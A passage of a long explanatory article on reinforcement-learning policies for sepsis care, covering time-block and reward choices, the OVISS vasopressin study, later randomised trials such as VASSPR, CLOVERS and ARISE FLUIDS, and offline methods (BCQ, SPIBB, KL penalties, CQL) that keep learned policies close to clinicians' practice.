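Sun and Tang compared time blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. Survival earned 100 points and death 0, and the doctors' policy had a value of 94.1. Policies trained on different block lengths are hard to compare, so Sun and Tang converted the doses between block lengths and tested every policy on data cut into each length. The table gives the estimates from weighted importance sampling, with the effective sample size (out of about 2,760 test stays) in brackets.

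| Block length in training | Value on one-hour test data | Value on four-hour test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 94.9 (163) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 94.9 (163) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 94.9 (162) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 94.4 (144) |

Sun and Tang favour one- and two-hour blocks as the best and most stable choice overall, but the evidence is weak. The highest estimate has the smallest effective sample size, and seven of the eight 95% confidence intervals include the doctors' value. All eight effective sample sizes are also below Rhee's proposed minimum of 10% of patients. Training these policies relied on a nearest-neighbours model of doctors' behaviour. When Sun and Tang used a neural network instead, the four-hour policy went from the highest value on the one-hour test data to the lowest, at 90.6.

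Shorter time blocks capture sudden changes better, but they make a policy harder to evaluate. Three days of care contain 18 decisions with four-hour blocks and 72 with one-hour blocks, and the policy can differ from the clinicians at each one. Block length can also affect whether a study finds a benefit. In the OVISS study of vasopressin, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant with two-hour blocks.

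### Choosing the reward

Researchers usually reward the program for patient survival, improvement in organ function, or both. *medR* (2026), a paper on automating the choice of reward, uses these standard designs for comparison. Under any of them, a program can learn something its designers did not intend.

A reward for survival penalises decisions that had little to do with a patient's death. Ji and colleagues describe a man who collapsed and developed pneumonia because of a large tumour in his lung. Twelve days after his data ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The −100 for his death counts against the fluid and vasopressor doses he received earlier, though no dose could have treated the cancer. In all five simulations, the model predicted that patients starting in his condition would survive on the program's doses. Such deaths may even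 out between treatments over thousands of patients, but in a state where only six patients received a treatment, one such death can change the recommendation.

A reward for lower SOFA scores has a different flaw, because the score depends on treatment as well as illness. Low blood pressure without drugs adds one point for circulation, while any dose of norepinephrine adds three or four. Starting norepinephrine for a patient with a MAP of 58 therefore raises her score by at least two points, even though it is the standard treatment. Giving the drug lowers the program's reward until the patient has recovered enough to stop it.

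When Lu and colleagues replaced their short-term reward with one based on how long patients lived and their SOFA score at the end of the stay, the programs became more aggressive. One version recommended the highest fluid dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% under the short-term reward. The recommendations also varied more between random seeds. Long-term outcomes are closer to what patients care about, but it is harder to tell how any single dose affected them.

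Researchers have also tried to learn the reward from doctors' written judgements. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on discharge summaries. They then used 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV to fit a reward that gives higher totals to stays with better grades. To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained every policy with the same algorithm and settings. In the records, the new policy was associated with more days free of organ support, faster recovery from shock and similar mortality compared with policies trained on standard rewards.

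This reward can distinguish a survivor who recovers fully from one who leaves hospital severely disabled, which a reward of +100 or −100 cannot. But the grades also involve value judgements. A patient who dies after a rapid decline that doctors might have prevented gets a 1, while one who dies after a long illness with persistent organ failure gets a 2. This distinction makes sense for judging the care a patient received, but using it as a reward could lead a program to favour treatment that only prolongs dying.

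## What happened when such changes in treatment were tested in randomised trials?

In March 2025 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, which had a much narrower scope than the AI Clinician. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program called OVISS to decide when a patient already on norepinephrine should also get vasopressin, a hormone that tightens blood vessels by a different route. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine isn't enough, but no randomised trial had established at what dose of norepinephrine to do so. OVISS recommended starting vasopressin earlier and in far more patients than doctors did. Nineteen months later, *JAMA* published a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin, which found no benefit.

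### Vasopressin for 87% of patients

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the program on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They divided up to five days of each patient's care into one-hour blocks, and in each block the program chose whether to start vasopressin. They tested the resulting rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table compares the rule with what doctors did at the 227 hospitals. All rows but the first give medians when vasopressin was started.

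| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule differs most from the doctors in who gets the drug. It would have given the drug to nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did, and they had treated most of those patients without it.

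The evidence that this would help came from the two methods that earlier studies had used. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's average reward at 31 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). An agreement analysis, weighted for recorded differences between patients, found an adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) when care matched the rule. The odds are the number of deaths per survivor, so if 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 lowers that to about 35%, or one death fewer for every 20 patients. This would be a remarkably large effect for a change in the timing of an old drug. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to reading such studies that uses OVISS as its example, compares this result with earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Those trials gave a pooled relative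 risk of death of 0.95, with a range of 0.87 to 1.04 that includes no effect.

The result also depended on the settings. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or weighted each part of the reward equally, and it weakened to an odds ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. On the 628 held-out patients from the training hospitals, the estimated gain was 15 points with an interval from −48 to 129, which is compatible with serious harm.

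The reward may have favoured vasopressin. According to Murray and colleagues, the program lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so nurses can usually turn the norepinephrine down once vasopressin is running. The program could therefore gain points by replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin, whether or not the patient was better. Murray and colleagues warn that such small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. With hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a death 100 hours away is only about 7 points, the same as the reward for seven prompt reductions in norepinephrine. The researchers' check with equal weights made survival count for even less. Murray and colleagues would have liked to see the opposite check, in which the smaller rewards could never exceed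 the penalty for death.

Local habits may also explain part of the rule. Doctors at the Californian hospitals typically started vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.14 µg/kg/min, while doctors at the 18 Pittsburgh hospitals, which supplied most of the outside patients, waited until 0.6. A program trained on the Californian records would therefore seem to start vasopressin early by Pittsburgh standards, even if it had learned nothing new about the drug. Local habits can't explain the 87%, though, because only a quarter of the patients in the training data received vasopressin.

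### What an E-value of 1.46 means

Kalimouttou and colleagues took hidden confounding more seriously than most of their predecessors and reported an *E-value*. This is the minimum strength that an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain a result completely. The factor has to be linked both to the treatment and to the outcome, beyond what the recorded measurements already capture, and the E-value is the risk ratio that both links would need to reach. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

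$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Death was common in these patients, so the odds ratio of 0.81 exaggerates the risk ratio. The usual correction is to take the square root, which gives 0.90. A protective result must be inverted before the formula is applied, so 0.90 becomes 1.11, and the formula gives 1.46, the value in the paper. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27. A hidden factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

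Whether 1.46 is reassuring depends on what is missing from the records. OVISS had no data on the source of the infection or on when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Suppose 30% of the patients whose care differed from the rule had an uncontrolled infection, against 20% of those whose care matched it. Uncontrolled infection would then have to multiply the risk of death by about 2.4 to produce the whole effect. That is more than 1.46, because the E-value is a minimum that applies only when the factor is very common in one of the groups. But a risk ratio of 2.4 is not far-fetched for septic shock with an abscess that nobody has drained. (The paper describes a confounder that raises both agreement with the rule and mortality. A factor like that would hide a benefit. To create a false one, it must push the two in opposite directions.)

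The researchers also ran two tests in which a sound analysis should find no association. The first checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It did not, but this test has little power to detect bias from illness that is more severe than the records show, because sicker patients are more likely to die in odd and even hours alike. The second, more useful test replaced the rule with a trivial one, to start vasopressin in everybody two hours after shock began, and found no significant link with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This is evidence that the analysis did not link just any early use of the drug to lower mortality.

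They also compared the rule with three simple alternatives, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues object that these alternatives have little clinical relevance, because guidelines and other evidence suggest a benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. They propose a threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min as a fairer comparison.

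The study was influential anyway. CHEST Physician covered it under a causal headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, although Natalie Achamallah, the intensive care specialist it quoted, cautioned that OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. A later review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, cited the rule's median of 0.20 µg/kg/min as one reason doctors could start vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend.

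### VASSPR: thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4

When OVISS appeared, a trial of almost the same question had been running for a year. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two strategies. In one month, nurses were to start vasopressin under the hospital's standing order when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. In the next month, the threshold was 0.4. A random draw decided which strategy each hospital used first.

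The design removes the main weakness of OVISS. The woman with pneumonia gets one threshold if she starts norepinephrine on 31 March and the other if she starts it on 1 April. How grey or confused she looks doesn't affect which one she gets, so the hidden differences between patients even out. The trial enrolled every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock. Doctors could ignore the threshold for any patient, but each patient was still counted under the strategy in force at the hospital when vasopressor treatment began.

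The hospitals enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reported in October that the researchers found no significant differences between the groups in survival, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more frequent with the lower threshold. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also concluded from the *JAMA* paper that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, told Europa Press that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding an expensive infusion that may be unnecessary.

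The higher threshold, 0.4, is close to the 0.37 at which doctors in the OVISS study typically started vasopressin, and the lower one, 0.1, is below the rule's 0.20. The lower threshold would also have greatly widened the use of the drug. Peltan and colleagues expected about 70% of their patients to reach a dose of 0.1 at some point, so a hospital that always followed the order would have given vasopressin to a share of patients not far from the rule's 87%.

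The trial was also large enough to have a fair chance of detecting an effect of the size that OVISS suggested. The protocol planned for 2,050 patients, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With nearly twice as many patients, the trial had the same chance of detecting a fall of about four percentage points, if the other assumptions held. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality across the whole trial by roughly 3.5 points, if it applied to the 70% of patients whom the threshold could affect and whose expected mortality was 40%. VASSPR had about a 70% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The comparison is rough because the OVISS figure describes hour-by-hour agreement with a rule, not the effect of a threshold, and because doctors' freedom to deviate would have narrowed the gap between the groups. A benefit of a point or two is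 still possible, but one as large as OVISS implied is now much less likely, at least from earlier vasopressin in general.

Like OVISS, other analyses of patient records had favoured starting vasopressin early. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* used the records of 3,105 patients to imitate a trial of starting vasopressin within six hours, and estimated a relative reduction in deaths of about 5%. An older randomised trial, VASST, found 28-day mortality of 35.4% with vasopressin and norepinephrine and 39.3% with norepinephrine alone, according to *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock*. Chance could explain that difference, but patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit. Kalimouttou and colleagues cited this subgroup in support of their rule, and Peltan and colleagues cited it as a reason to run their trial.

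A small study from November 2026 shows how easily agreement with a rule can look beneficial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at one hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Mortality was 30.6% among patients whose care followed the protocol and 52.6% among the rest. After adjustment for severity, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when doctors had not followed it. That is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.44 for following the protocol, a much larger apparent benefit than OVISS's 0.81, although the protocol was a one-line rule that involved no machine learning.

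The reported percentages suggest that this is because the two groups differed in how sick they were. Of the 98 patients who counted as treated by the protocol, about 63 never got vasopressin, which means their norepinephrine dose stayed below 0.25 and they were never among the sickest. Of the 57 whose care departed from the protocol, about 38 had reached that dose. Adjusting for a SOFA score will not remove all of this difference, and de Nadal says confounding by indication may remain.

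### Less fluid and more vasopressor

Three large trials, none connected to the program, have since tested strategies that resemble the AI Clinician's average advice. Doctors had argued for years, based on physiology and the same sort of observational data, that large volumes of fluid do harm.

CLASSIC, published in 2022, enrolled patients in European intensive care units who were in septic shock and had already received at least a litre of fluid. Half then received more only for specific reasons, such as signs that their organs were badly short of blood, and half received standard care. The median volume given in intensive care was 1.8 litres in the restrictive group and 3.8 litres in the standard group. CLOVERS, published in 2023, enrolled American patients at an earlier stage of care, when their blood pressure was still low after one to three litres. The restrictive group received about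 2.1 litres less fluid over the next 24 hours than the group assigned to more fluid. Its patients also received vasopressors sooner, and 59% of them received one, compared with 37% of the other group.

The ARISE FLUIDS trial reported its results in June 2026. It enrolled 1,000 adults in the emergency departments of 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, according to *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, the research institute that managed the trial in New Zealand. According to Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS*, the trial tested the choice doctors face after the first litre or two of fluid, between giving more and holding back to start vasopressors early.

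| Trial | Patients | Outcome measured | Less fluid | More fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | Died within 90 days | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | Died before going home, by day 90 | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1,000 | Median days alive and out of hospital, of 90 | 76 | 76 |

In CLOVERS, the confidence interval for the effect of restricting fluid ran from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.6 more. In CLASSIC, it ran from 4.7 fewer to 4.9 more. The AI Clinician's estimated value implied that deaths in hospital would fall from 16.4% to about 8%. CLOVERS tested a general shift from fluid to vasopressors in patients who died at a similar rate to the AI Clinician's test patients, and even the largest reduction within its confidence interval was only about half that size.

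The trials also have limits. One emergency doctor who rated ARISE FLUIDS for McMaster PLUS, a service that grades new medical studies, pointed out that even the group assigned more fluid did not get the 30 mL/kg specified in American rules. If both groups received moderate amounts, the trial provides little evidence about extreme ones. All three trials enrolled patients for whom either strategy seemed reasonable. Some of the AI Clinician's most striking departures were for patients whom no doctor would have put in such a trial, like the woman recovering from a heart bypass for whom it recommended a vasopressor.

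### Can a learned policy work if its average change does not?

A defender of these programs can fairly object that each trial compared two strategies applied to everybody, while a learned policy is meant to vary treatment between patients. An average effect of zero can hide large benefits for some patients and large harms for others.

If less fluid lowered mortality from 20% to 10% in half of patients and raised it from 20% to 30% in the other half, a trial like CLOVERS would find 20% mortality in both arms. A policy that restricted fluid only for those who benefit would cut mortality to 15%, a larger reduction than most intensive care treatments achieve. The trials' main results don't rule out this possibility. Komorowski and colleagues had argued from the start that trials of two or three rules can't cover the range of possible policies, and Kalimouttou and colleagues make the same point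 about vasopressors.

But that gain comes entirely from telling the two kinds of patient apart. In the same example, a policy that identifies them correctly 60% of the time reduces mortality only to 19%, and one that guesses at random leaves it at 20%. Before the trials, a program that recommended less fluid overall could have been right simply because doctors gave too much. The trials weakened that reason, so the case for such a program now depends on its ability to pick out the right patients. Learning to do this from records is harder than learning an average effect, because the program must reliably estimate the effect in each kind of patient from fewer cases, and because doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating similar patients differently distort these comparisons.

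The reply is also weaker for OVISS than for the AI Clinician. The OVISS rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so most of any benefit would have to come from using the drug more widely and earlier rather than from withholding it. VASSPR tested a closely related change. The rule does use lactate, SOFA score and time since shock began as well as the norepinephrine dose, and it might time each patient's dose better than a threshold can. But when patients eventually received vasopressin as the rule advised, doctors had started it in the recommended hour only 14% of the time, so the records contain few examples of the rule's exact timing.

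In both weighted importance sampling and agreement analysis, a shift in average treatment had appeared to improve survival, in large samples and in more than one set of hospitals. When randomised trials tested shifts in the same direction, survival did not change measurably. No trial assigned anyone to the learned policies, so the trials do not prove the estimates false. They do show that such estimates, even after outside validation in thousands of patients, are poor grounds for expecting a benefit.

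The individualised part could be tested directly without another trial, because Peltan and colleagues plan to let other researchers request VASSPR's data. Researchers could group patients by whether the OVISS rule would have recommended starting vasopressin at the lower threshold or waiting, then compare the two strategies within each group. If the rule correctly identifies who benefits, the lower threshold should save lives only in the group for whom the rule recommended it. Because the trial assigned thresholds at random, hidden differences in severity could not produce that pattern. Few patients would be in the waiting group, which limits what the comparison could detect, but even a rough answer would be more useful than another estimate from observational records.

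### Trials of the programs themselves

Very few researchers have let a learned dosing policy guide real patients' treatment. In the best-known example, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained RL-DITR on hospital records to recommend daily insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. They tested it in simulation and against doctors with different levels of experience, then used it under doctors' supervision in a trial with 16 inpatients. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar.

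This shows that the program could work on a ward without obvious harm. But without a comparison group, we can't tell whether patients did better than they would have with a doctor's doses, because people admitted to hospital with high blood sugar usually improve once staff control their meals and adjust their insulin every day.

Insulin dosing is also a much easier problem than sepsis. A blood sugar reading shows within hours whether the dose was right, and the target is close to what doctors and patients want. The same is true of anaesthesia, where Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues reported in 2014 that a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept healthy volunteers at a chosen depth of unconsciousness with the drug propofol. Its designers could train it in a simulator because propofol's effects on the brain are quick and fairly well understood. No simulator of sepsis is that good, and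 doctors may not know whether a litre of fluid helped until the patient leaves hospital or dies.

Kalimouttou and colleagues mention two further clinical studies in diabetes. One combined reinforcement learning with a simpler method to advise people who inject insulin several times a day. The other, the REINFORCE trial, used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medication, not to choose doses.

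No trial appears to have assigned patients with sepsis to care guided by the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. Such a trial would need about 7,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to 27%, and more if it randomised whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Until recently, it would have been impractical to run a trial that large for each new program, let alone each new version.

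VASSPR may offer a cheaper way to run such trials. The hospitals built the two thresholds into their ordering software, which made the assigned strategy the default and showed an alert when a doctor ordered vasopressors without it. They collected nearly all the data from routine records, and Europa Press reports that Intermountain is already using the same system for other trials. Another team plans to randomise individual patients in a similar way in its CASPER-Pilot study. According to the registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, software inside the widely used Epic record system will assign patients with septic shock at random to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot mainly tests whether doctors follow the prompts closely enough for the two groups to receive different treatment. In a trial like VASSPR, a learned policy could replace one of the thresholds if its recommendations were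 safe enough for a hospital to make them the default.

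## How do algorithms keep a learned policy close to clinicians' practice?

Learned policies have been least trustworthy where they recommended treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Many researchers therefore add an *anchor*, a penalty or constraint that keeps the learned policy close to a reference policy, here clinicians' practice. Anchors range from the tightest, which make the policy simply imitate clinicians, to the loosest, which only lower the estimated value of rare treatments.

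An invented example shows how the anchors differ. Doctors have given patients in a particular state treatment A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so each Q-value is an estimated chance of survival: 0.80 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.95 for C. The doctors' mix has an estimated value of 0.81. An algorithm with no anchor gives all of these patients C.

### Copying clinicians, or choosing among their usual treatments

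*Behaviour cloning* ignores outcomes and trains a model to predict what the doctor did. It minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded decisions. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the doctors' frequencies, so the clone gives A, B and C in the proportions 70, 25 and 5. It can't overrate C, because it doesn't estimate values. For the same reason it can't discover that B is better than A, however many patients the records contain.

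Imitation also doesn't reproduce clinicians' practice exactly. Pei and colleagues trained a small network to imitate doctors' sepsis treatment and slightly sharpened its probabilities. When they evaluated it against a separately trained model of the same doctors, the effective sample size was only 2.46 out of 500 patients.

The next step is to let the algorithm choose by Q-value, but only among treatments that doctors use fairly often. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* introduced this idea as batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, for continuous actions such as the force of a robot's motor. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simplified it for a fixed list of actions:

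$$\pi(s) = \underset{a\,:\; G(a\mid s)\,/\,\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a\mid s)\; >\; \tau}{\arg\max}\; Q(s,a)$$

Here $G$ is a behaviour clone and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In the example, doctors use B 0.36 times as often as A, and C 0.07 times as often. A threshold of 0.3 therefore rules out C, and the policy chooses B. A threshold of 0.05 allows C, and one of 0.5 leaves only A. With $\tau = 0$ the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it copies the doctors' most common choice. The same restriction applies to the maximum in Bellman's equation, so when C is ruled out, an inflated estimate of its value can't inflate the values of earlier decisions.

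Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline algorithms on Atari games, using 10 million recorded moves by one partly trained program. Most of the algorithms played worse than that program. BCQ matched or beat the program's play without its random moves, and the researchers likened this result to a robust form of imitation. Such imitation is a useful safeguard, but it falls short of the large improvements that the sepsis studies reported.

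BCQ's threshold filters treatments by how common they are, even though the reliability of an estimate depends on how many patients received the treatment. If 20,000 decisions fall in this state, 1,000 of them used C, which is enough for a reliable estimate, but a threshold of 0.3 still excludes it. In a state with five decisions, a treatment that two patients received passes, even though two patients are too few for a reliable estimate.

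### Falling back on clinicians where the records are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use counts instead. Their method, SPIBB, sets a minimum count, $N_\wedge$. Where a treatment falls short of it, the learned policy copies the clinicians' probability. All the remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded treatment has the highest Q-value:

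$$\pi(a\mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(a\mid s) & \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge \\[4pt] \sum_{a':\,N(s,a')\ge N_\wedge} \pi_b(a'\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the best well-recorded treatment} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the state has 100 recorded decisions and the minimum is ten. Only five of those decisions were for C, so the policy still gives C to 5% of patients and gives B to the other 95%. With 1,000 decisions, 50 would be for C, so the policy would give C to everyone. The AI Clinician's recommendation for the woman recovering from heart surgery was based on six earlier patients, so a minimum of ten would have blocked it.

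Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the policy may use a rare treatment less often than clinicians do but never more often. It can drop C if the data suggest C works badly, but a lucky result in two or three patients can't lead it to favour C. This version did better in most of their simulations, and was even safer, but their proof of safety doesn't cover it.

For the stricter version, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

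$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi_b) + \big[\hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi_b)\big] - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

The bracket is the estimated gain over clinicians, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and treatments. In words, the policy's value is at least the clinicians' value plus the estimated gain, minus an error margin that shrinks as the minimum count rises.

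The proof assumes that patients' conditions fall into a finite set of states, that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and treatment, and that the probability of clinicians choosing each treatment is known. Hospital records meet none of these assumptions exactly. Researchers group continuous measurements into states, which loses part of the patient's history, and they have to estimate what clinicians would do.

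The margin is also enormous for a problem the size of the AI Clinician's, with 750 states, 25 treatments, a discount factor of 0.99 and returns of up to 100 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points with 95% confidence would require about 68 billion recorded decisions for each pair of state and treatment. Gottesman and colleagues had about 250,000 in total. With a minimum of ten decisions per pair, the margin exceeds 400,000 points on a scale from −100 to +100.

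Researchers choose the minimum by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used ten, which seemed the best compromise in its tests. For a hospital using SPIBB, a minimum of ten is a sensible precaution but provides no meaningful guarantee. SPIBB may still work well at such settings, since the bound covers the worst case. When Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 random data sets in a small simulated maze, SPIBB did better than earlier methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

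### Charging the policy for moving away

Another approach lets the policy use any treatment clinicians use, at a price. The price is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical. The algorithm maximises the expected Q-value minus $\lambda$ times this divergence:

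$$\max_\pi\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(a) - \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)} + 1\right] - \mu = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \pi_b(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}\, e^{-1-\mu/\lambda}$$

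The last factor is the same for every treatment, so it only scales the probabilities to sum to 1. The best policy is therefore proportional to the behaviour policy times $\exp(Q/\lambda)$. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the same result with a general reference distribution. Developers of language models apply the same penalty. The formula still holds over a sequence of decisions if the penalties for later departures are subtracted from each Q-value.

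With $\lambda = 0.1$, and after dividing out a common factor, the weights in the example are

- A: 0.70
- B: 0.25 × $e^{0.2}$ = 0.305
- C: 0.05 × $e^{1.5}$ = 0.224

so C gets 0.224 ÷ 1.229, or about 18%. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $\lambda$. Its last column supposes that 0.95 is an overestimate and that only 70% of patients who get C survive.

| Policy | A | B | C | Estimated survival | Real survival if C's is 70% |
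|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 70% | 25% | 5% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| λ = 1 | 69.1% | 25.2% | 5.7% | 81.4% | 79.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 56.9% | 24.8% | 18.2% | 83.2% | 78.7% |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 94.8% | 70.2% |

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the policy is held less closely to clinicians' practice, and its estimated survival rises while real survival falls. At $\lambda = 0.02$ the policy is estimated to save 13 or 14 more patients in every hundred than the clinicians do, but it actually loses about ten more. An error of $\varepsilon$ in a treatment's Q-value multiplies the odds of choosing that treatment by $e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$, so an error of 0.25 raises the odds about 12-fold at $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 270,000-fold at $\lambda = 0.02$. Researchers can't use the survival estimates to choose $\lambda$, because the estimates look best when the policy is least constrained.

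Like BCQ, the KL penalty does not account for how many patients an estimate is based on. The penalty for moving towards C is the same whether five patients received it or 1,000, although a survival estimate would typically be off by about 18 percentage points with five patients and about one with 1,000. The formula gives zero probability to any treatment that clinicians never use, but a neural network that estimates clinicians' probabilities seldom outputs an exact zero. If the network estimated C's probability at one in a thousand, the policy would still give C to more than half of the patients at $\lambda = 0.02$.

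### Marking down the value of rare treatments

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, leaves the choice of treatment free and changes the Q-values. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

The second part is the usual fit to Bellman's equation. In the first part, the logarithm depends most on the highest Q-values, so minimising it mainly lowers those. The term after it raises the Q-values of treatments that doctors gave. For a common treatment the two effects roughly cancel, but if a rare treatment has a high Q-value, the main effect is to lower it.

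This is an anchor too, although the formula never mentions distance from clinicians. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that, without approximation error, CQL lowers a policy's value according to its chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_b(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

In the example, the divergence is 0.43 for always giving A, 3 for always giving B and 19 for always giving C. For a single decision, the reduction is $\alpha$ times the divergence. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the three values become 0.796, 0.79 and 0.76, so A has the highest value. With $\alpha = 0.005$, they become 0.798, 0.805 and 0.855, so C is highest. No setting of $\alpha$ makes B the best of the three, although a cautious doctor might prefer its modest, well-supported improvement.

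Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough for the amount of data, the estimated value of the learned policy will not exceed its true value. The proof covers only the policy's average value, and the estimates for common treatments can still be too high. CQL constrains the policy least of these methods because it doesn't rule out any treatment. If an untried treatment still has the highest estimated value after the penalty, the policy recommends it.

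### Anchored policies in intensive care

A simple way to keep a learned policy close to clinicians' practice is to use it for some patients and leave the rest to clinicians. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, 2018) trained a network on 17,898 patients to predict how a patient's measurements would change. They cloned the clinicians' policy, then improved the clone in small steps on simulated patients. Because the simulation was less accurate for the mildest and the sickest patients, they also tested blends that used the clinicians' policy for those groups.

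| Low SOFA | Medium SOFA | High SOFA | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | Program | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
| Program | Program | Clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.35 |
| Clinicians | Program | Clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| Program | Clinicians | Program | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |
| Clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |

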